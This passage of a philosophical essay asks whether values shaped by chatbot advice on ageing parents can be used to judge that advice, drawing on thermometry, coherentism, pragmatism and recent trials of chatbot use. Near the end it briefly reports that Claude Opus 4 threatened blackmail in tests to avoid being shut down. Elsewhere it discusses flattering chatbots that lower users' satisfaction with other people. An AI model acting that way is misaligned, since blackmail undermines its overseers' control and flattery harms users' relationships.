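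The term comes from a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that the participants' standards had changed, and proposed having people rate their earlier selves again after such a programme. This "then-test" compares past and present by one standard, but memory can distort it, especially when people expect to have improved.

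Developers have an advantage here because they can store old advice unchanged. They could ask people to rate the same 200 answers every year, mixed in with new ones. If ratings of the old answers rose, that would show, without relying on anyone's memory, that the raters' standard had changed, but not which standard was better.

The philosopher Leah McClimans thinks researchers should learn from changes like these. The main example in Walker's *Understanding Patients’ Voices*, a review of McClimans's book on the subject, is people who lose mobility and report a rising quality of life. Researchers used to dismiss such reports as mistakes. McClimans replies that these people may have found other things to enjoy, so "quality of life" now means something different to them. She recommends revising the questionnaires continually, and thinks the attempt to measure quality of life partly creates what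 the questionnaires measure.

Suppose the chatbot's users visit their fathers less and say that family life has improved. On McClimans's approach, researchers should take this seriously, and it may be true. But a developer may profit when its users come to expect less from their families, whereas nobody profits when a patient learns to enjoy quieter pleasures. McClimans would include even people whose views commercial interests may have corrupted, and would test what they say in discussion with others. That seems right, provided some of the others haven't used the chatbot.

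### A thermometer for moral judgments

The chatbot's training already resembles the early history of the thermometer. The table shows what would correspond to each part.

| Measuring heat | Judging advice |
|---|---|
| Feeling that something is hot or cold | A person's immediate reaction to a case |
| Thermoscope | An AI judge that says which of two answers is better |
| Fixed points | Judgments nearly everyone shares, such as that abandoning a helpless father is wrong |
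| Numerical thermometer | An AI judge that scores each answer |
| Regnault's test | Comparing judges built in the same way from different people's ratings |
| Kelvin's scale | A definition of good advice that doesn't depend on any particular judge |

An AI judge could correct the people it learned from, as the thermoscope corrected people's judgments of temperature by touch. If a rater approves of an answer in the morning but rejects it when tired, a judge trained on thousands of ratings may show which reaction was unusual.

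To apply Regnault's test, a developer could train five judges on ratings from five randomly chosen groups and give them 300 new answers about ageing parents. Agreement about abandoning a helpless father would mean little, because the developer would have trained all five to rate it as wrong. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers also agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to. Cases in between are more informative, such as a daughter who moves abroad but phones every day. If some judges rate her conduct as acceptable and others rate it as wrong, the developer has a reason not to rely on judges of this type for such cases, even without knowing the right answer.

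Counting how often judges reach opposite verdicts is safer here than comparing their scores. Isaac's argument about precision requires the distances between numbers to mean something, and the step from 2 to 3 on a scale of moral approval may not equal the step from 8 to 9. If the numbers only rank the options, a developer can make the judges' scores look closer by relabelling the scale with new numbers in the same order.

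An AI judge that passes its tests could still fail on unfamiliar cases. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, discusses a similar worry about instruments: a new one may agree with an old one across the range they share and go wrong beyond it. Jalloh argues that physicists can answer this worry with dimensional analysis, which uses the units of physical quantities to constrain how they can be related. Moral judgments have no units, so developers have no similar safeguard when an AI judge assesses cases too long or complicated for people to check.

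### Where the comparison breaks down

The boiling point of water doesn't depend on what the thermometer reads. A thermometer can disturb what it measures, as De Luc found when putting one into his airless water let some air back in, but such disturbances don't generally tend to make the thermometer look right. By contrast, people who take a chatbot's advice may come to approve of it, and their approval makes the chatbot look right.

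Suppose a thermometer maker has put the boiling mark two degrees too low, and that each time someone uses the thermometer, the boiling point of water moves half the remaining distance toward the mark. After ten uses, the gap is 0.002 degrees. The readings have converged and become very precise, but the thermometer is no better made than before. Convergence and precision are evidence of a fixed point only if using the instrument doesn't move the thing measured toward the instrument's marks.

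There may also be no single quantity to find. Regnault assumed that the bath had one temperature, so he could blame his mercury thermometers when they disagreed. If five judges disagree about the daughter, the judges may be faulty, or the question may have more than one acceptable answer. Chang would be less troubled by this. When psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories kept changing, he told them that change was fine if they managed it iteratively, and that a stable result is worth something even if it isn't the best possible. This is good advice about classification but less reassuring about morality, since a stable arrangement in which daughters do all the caring could be very bad for them.

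Finally, agreement among instruments of one type may show only that they are built alike. A hundred mercury thermometers in ordinary glass could all read 354°C when the air thermometer reads 350°C. Regnault exposed the problem by trying other kinds of glass. Judges trained on different raters' answers may still share a base model, instructions and most of their training text, so their agreement should count for less, as it would with any correlated sources.

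### What survives

The thermoscope corrected the sensations that had first given people reason to trust it. Regnault's test of consistency also keeps much of its power to rule out unreliable judges. Even someone who thinks the question about the daughter has several acceptable answers should distrust a judge that changes its verdict when a developer merely rewords the case.

Researchers could also test whether people's values are following the AI by running an experiment on the whole loop, giving some groups a chatbot that leans toward adult children and others one that leans toward parents. If the groups moved toward the same view over several years, the cause would be something other than the chatbots' initial leanings, perhaps good reasons or a bias that the groups share. If each group moved toward its own chatbot's view and stayed there, its growing satisfaction would not be evidence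 that the advice was good.

The best model for a stronger test is Claude Pouillet's 1837 measurement of the freezing point of mercury. He used a thermocouple, which works by electric current, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree, and he had checked the thermocouple against the expansion of air. Chang calls this a "consistent ring" of methods, according to NYU's notes. Their agreement was persuasive because methods based on electricity, alcohol and air were unlikely to go wrong in the same way. A comparable test of the chatbot's advice would need sources that differ as much as these, such as arguments from principle, the reactions of people who have never used a chatbot, and what happens to the fathers and daughters who follow the advice.

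## Can lived consequences supply evidence from outside the loop?

The consequences for families who follow a chatbot's advice look like evidence that no chatbot can alter. If a frail man falls and breaks his hip after his daughter takes a chatbot's advice to move abroad, the hip is broken whatever he, she and the chatbot think about daughters who move abroad. Critics say that coherentism leaves out evidence of this kind. According to their "isolation objection", coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee any contact with the world, just as a well-plotted novel can be more coherent than an honest history.

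### How experience gets in

BonJour replied in 1985 that some beliefs, which he called "cognitively spontaneous", simply occur to people. Someone who glances at a desk and sees a red book doesn't infer that the book is there. Under BonJour's observation requirement, a system of beliefs can justify claims about the world only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are very likely to be true. Such a system keeps receiving beliefs that nobody chose, and some of them may contradict beliefs already in it. If it stays coherent for a long time anyway, BonJour argued, the most likely explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

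But a belief can be spontaneous without being independent. The man who judged that his colleague was free to leave her frail father may have done so at once, without reasoning from principles, because he had spent a year reading a chatbot's advice. If BonJour's requirement were extended to moral reactions, this one would satisfy it.

Paul Thagard's theory shows why fit alone isn't enough. Thagard treats coherence as a matter of sorting claims into those to accept and those to reject. If two claims fit together, people should accept both or reject both. If two claims conflict, people should accept one and reject the other. Take these three:

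- **Good advice:** the chatbot's advice is good for families.
- **Neglect:** the advice leaves frail parents without help.
- **Falls:** more parents have lain injured for hours since their children began using the chatbot.

Neglect would explain the falls, so those two claims fit together, but neglect conflicts with the claim that the advice was good. Someone can satisfy both constraints by accepting the neglect and the falls and denying that the advice was good. They can satisfy them equally well by accepting that the advice was good and denying the neglect and the falls, so they can dismiss the parents' injuries without making their beliefs less coherent.

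Thagard breaks the tie with a principle of data priority, which gives reports of observations some acceptability before anyone considers how well they fit with other claims. Rejecting the figures on falls now reduces coherence, which favors the first answer. This priority is rightly limited. If the hospital had just changed how it counts falls, other claims could still outweigh the figures.

Susan Haack compared knowledge to a crossword in her 1993 book *Evidence and Inquiry*. The clues stand for experience, and the crossing entries stand for beliefs that support one another. In an empty three-by-three grid, BAT, APE and TEN work both across and down, and so do CAR, AGE and RED. Without clues, nobody could say which solution is right, but the clue "flying mammal" for the top row rules out the second.

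In Haack's crossword analogy, how well justified an entry is depends on its clue, on the entries that cross it, and on how secure those entries are without it. An AI system could mislead a solver by pencilling in wrong entries, but the clues would tend to expose them. It would do more damage if it could reword the clues, because that would weaken the check on wrong entries.

These replies concede a lot to weak foundationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Thagard's theory as weak foundationalism because it gives priority to data, and notes that BonJour gradually retreated from coherentism. Haack presented her view, "foundherentism", as a position between foundationalism and coherentism.

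The concession does little to weaken the case for using AI-shaped values to judge AI. The critic's narrower premise already allowed for support from elsewhere, and observations could provide it even if each has only slight credibility. But a defender of these values can no longer say only that they fit together. The defender must also name the observations that support them and show that AI didn't manufacture those observations.

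### Testing a value by living with it

An event such as a broken hip is not itself a moral judgment, but pragmatists, who assess ideas largely by what happens when people act on them, have tried to connect the two. The American pragmatist John Dewey treated value judgments as hypotheses. A woman who judges that she should move abroad is predicting, among other things, that she will still endorse the choice once she has lived with its results. Dewey also distinguished finding something satisfying, which is a fact about how it feels now, from judging it satisfactory, which is a claim about how it will turn out. A rating given straight after a conversation with a chatbot mostly measures whether the user found it satisfying.

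John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different "experiments of living", provided they don't injure others, because practice shows what a way of life is worth. His own youth was one such experiment. His father educated him at home on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principles, and so supplied both the boy's values and the standard for judging how he turned out. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about. He realised that he wouldn't, and was depressed for months. Reading Wordsworth helped, and he concluded that his education had neglected the feelings.

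Mill had no rival theory when his depression began. He had been brought up to want certain things, but his upbringing couldn't make the prospect of getting them appealing. Still, this is only one case, and his depression may have had other causes, such as overwork.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies the idea to whole societies. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how people can tell whether a change in norms was progress without assuming that their present norms are right. She proposes examining the process behind the change. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, they have some reason to think the new ones are better. She names reducing bias and conducting experiments in living as two ways to discover better norms.

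Anderson's main case is the abolition of slavery. She argues that power biases moral judgment because people who profit from an arrangement can ignore complaints from those it harms. Slaveholders had heard of the Golden Rule, but it changed few of their minds. Mass resistance, including by enslaved people, made the complaints harder to ignore. Abolition then produced results that nobody could have known beforehand. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she adds that an experiment like abolition is more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret it.

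Jamaica shows why it matters how we interpret consequences. Britain abolished slavery there in 1834 but made most freed people go on working for their former owners, largely without pay, as "apprentices". Resistance in Jamaica and a campaign in Britain helped end this system in 1838. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people wouldn't work without compulsion. After 1838, many left the estates, or worked there only part of the time, and grew food on their own plots to eat and sell. Sugar production fell, and planters called emancipation a failure. But the freed people were working, and by refusing the planters' terms they showed what they took freedom to mean.

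Anderson argues that such struggles shaped how societies understood freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs. In Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people's participation led to freer working arrangements than many white abolitionists had argued for. This is good evidence that something outside the abolitionists' own system of beliefs influenced the outcome, since the outcome went beyond what that system recommended.

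But people have to interpret consequences before they can use them as evidence. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks abolition was far from inevitable, since no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery existed before the British one of the 1700s. If he is right, the suffering slavery caused was visible for thousands of years before such a campaign arose.

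### What a chatbot can talk people out of

An AI system may well cause the loneliness that people report. Their reports are still evidence, because people want to know the effects of the system's advice. The reports would be unreliable if the AI got people to say they were less lonely while leaving them just as lonely.

The table ranks kinds of evidence from the hardest to talk people out of to the easiest.

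| Evidence | Example | How an AI system could still distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, illness and death | The father breaks his hip | By discouraging a call to the doctor, so that nobody records it |
| Feelings reported at the time | He says he is lonely tonight | By changing what he expects of an evening alone |
| Recorded behaviour | His daughter flies home | By recommending the flight |
| Ratings of a longer period | He gives his year 7 out of 10 | By changing what he compares it with |
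| Explanations | He blames his own carelessness | By suggesting a cause |
| Moral verdicts | He says she was right to go | By arguing for the verdict |

The order of the rows is a judgment, and the second and third could arguably be swapped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to put feelings above behaviour. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Yet the two groups' well-being did not differ. The conversations apparently affected people's behaviour more than their feelings.

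Behaviour is stronger evidence than people's own accounts of it because the two can differ. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, they reported spending much less time on AI than a control group did. But ChatGPT usage data, which about half of the original participants shared, showed no significant difference. People may also like advice without changing their behaviour, as happened with the charity pledges in the experiment by Maier and colleagues.

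The problem with the ranking is that the evidence at the top reveals the least about values. A broken hip is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether the daughter should have stayed. Her father's judgment of her bears directly on that question, but it is also the evidence a chatbot could most easily have changed.

### Trials of chatbot use

Randomised trials avoid the problem with explanations because they don't rely on participants to identify the cause. If researchers assign people to different chatbots at random and one group ends up lonelier, the comparison shows that the chatbots caused the difference, even if every participant blames something else.

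Several trials from 2025 and 2026 have measured well-being. Two varied the chatbot's manner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an app designed to improve students' well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke.

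| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Well-being −0.09 at once, −0.02 later (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and different topics | Small differences; heavier users were lonelier |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional health 0.00, social health +0.04 (neither significant) |
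| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattering or neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions −0.20 |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Well-being app or waiting list | Positive mood +0.33 at week 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI or one day | Loneliness −0.10, and −0.16 two weeks later |

The effects are in standard deviations, except those from Luettgau and colleagues, who used units of a combined well-being score. The effects are small. With a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, a random person from the better-off group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, if scores follow a bell curve.

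The trials have mixed results on whether chatbots are good or bad for people, and those results depend heavily on what was compared. The well-being app helped its users compared with people on a waiting list, but the users may have rated themselves more favourably because they expected to benefit. Two of the trial's researchers also work for the company that makes the app. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, everyone used a chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

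According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the texting partners had briefly met in person first, and cites experiments in which AI companions did relieve loneliness for up to about a week.

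The trial by Zhao and colleagues is the most relevant to ordinary use, because 84% of its participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people in person, and some turned to family or colleagues with questions they would have asked a chatbot. They spent about as much time working as before, and their emotional state didn't measurably change. However, participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the group that gave up AI.

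Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that well-being can stay outside the loop. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking AI rated their desire for future AI companionship about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one, but their emotional and social health was no better. The relationship-seeking AI had increased demand for AI like itself without producing the benefits that might have justified it. Its appeal was also fading, as its lead in how engaging people found it fell from 11 points at the first session to 4 at the twentieth. A developer that trained on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the AI later.

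### A result against a shared value

Suppose users and a chatbot agree that a good adviser makes people feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people seem to think so. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. The flattering one was the chatbot that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

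People usually also value feeling understood because, between friends, it tends to go with closer relationships and more openness to other views. If they value it in a chatbot for the same reason, they should expect the chatbot to help them get on with others, or at least to do no harm. In the three-week trial, users of the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but no more understood by other people. They rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, a difference too small for any user to have detected in their own life.

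A defender of the shared value could say that the chatbot had shown users how badly their friends treated them. The researchers tested a version of this with 1,099 other people and found that one flattering conversation didn't increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. That doesn't rule out an effect over three weeks.

Alternatively, users may have begun to judge the same friends by a higher standard. The data give this some support. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. If users' standards did rise, their friendships may have been as good as ever. But a user who wanted an adviser partly to help them enjoy other people's company would still have a reason to reconsider the adviser.

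The result should lower people's confidence in the shared value, but it doesn't refute it, particularly since the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory. Someone who values feeling understood for its own sake could also accept the loss, having learned from the trial what they give up by holding that value.

### What the trials miss

The longest of these trials lasted six weeks, which is too short to test how people should treat their parents. Some effects may also appear late. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI came to feel more competent and more in control of their lives, but the difference was significant only two weeks after the trial. Other consequences can't be undone, and a daughter may learn that she was wrong to stay away only after her father has died.

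Researchers also can't ethically expose people to the worst harms. Luettgau and colleagues screened every message and replaced any that seemed harmful, so their trial provides little evidence about what harmful advice would do.

All these trials measured the people who used the AI systems, not the parents, partners and friends whom those people then treated differently. A trial of the chatbot's advice on ageing parents should also record the parents' falls, hospital stays and loneliness. Ideally, these parents wouldn't use the chatbot themselves. Before the trial starts, both generations should help choose which outcomes to measure.

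Anderson's mechanism works best when the people an arrangement harms can resist it and dispute what it means. Hens and future generations can't, and a person with advanced dementia can do so only a little. Researchers can measure a hen's injuries and stress, but people have to decide whether these matter.

Judging whether a consequence is good or bad still requires values. A planter could call the fall in Jamaican sugar production a disaster, while a freed family eating its own crops could call it a success. Lived consequences therefore don't provide a value-free standard, but they can still break the circle if AI hasn't shaped the values used to classify them or if both sides of the dispute accept those values. Defenders and critics of the chatbot can probably agree that it is bad for a man to lie injured for hours, but they would find it harder to agree on how often a good daughter visits.

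AI might change even the basic values. If a chatbot persuaded people that loneliness is independence, they might stop counting it as a harm. But loneliness is partly a wish for company, and a lonely person who accepted the new description could still have that wish. Some experiences are therefore hard to explain away, though people can also get used to a great deal.

### Only one side gets hurt

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that values began with living things' need to maintain themselves. An organism must keep finding food and repairing damage or it dies. Evolution therefore gave animals internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it kills them. Language models don't maintain themselves in this way. They produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts.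 Heylighen therefore concludes that they have no drives of their own and can't suffer, although they absorb human values from their training text.

The claim about drives is open to dispute. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, and a system that learned such behaviour from human text could be dangerous without a metabolism. But the narrower claim that matters here is that the chatbot won't suffer the hunger that its bad advice may cause a frail father.

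If only people bear the consequences of living by a value, an AI system's endorsement of that value adds no lived evidence to theirs. The AI has learned about loneliness only from what people have written, so its agreement that a lonely life is acceptable isn't based on having lived one. When people's experience conflicts with a value that they and the AI both endorse, the AI's endorsement therefore shouldn't count against that experience.

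An AI system won't learn from bad consequences unless somebody arranges it. A child who touches a hot stove learns at once, but if a chatbot is trained on immediate ratings, those ratings can't reflect a fall in the kitchen that happens later. Six months on, a developer could ask a sample of users and their relatives what happened, and train on those answers too. Some users' relatives will have died or lost touch by then, and the developer would have to count them, or the answers would come mostly from families for whom the advice had worked.
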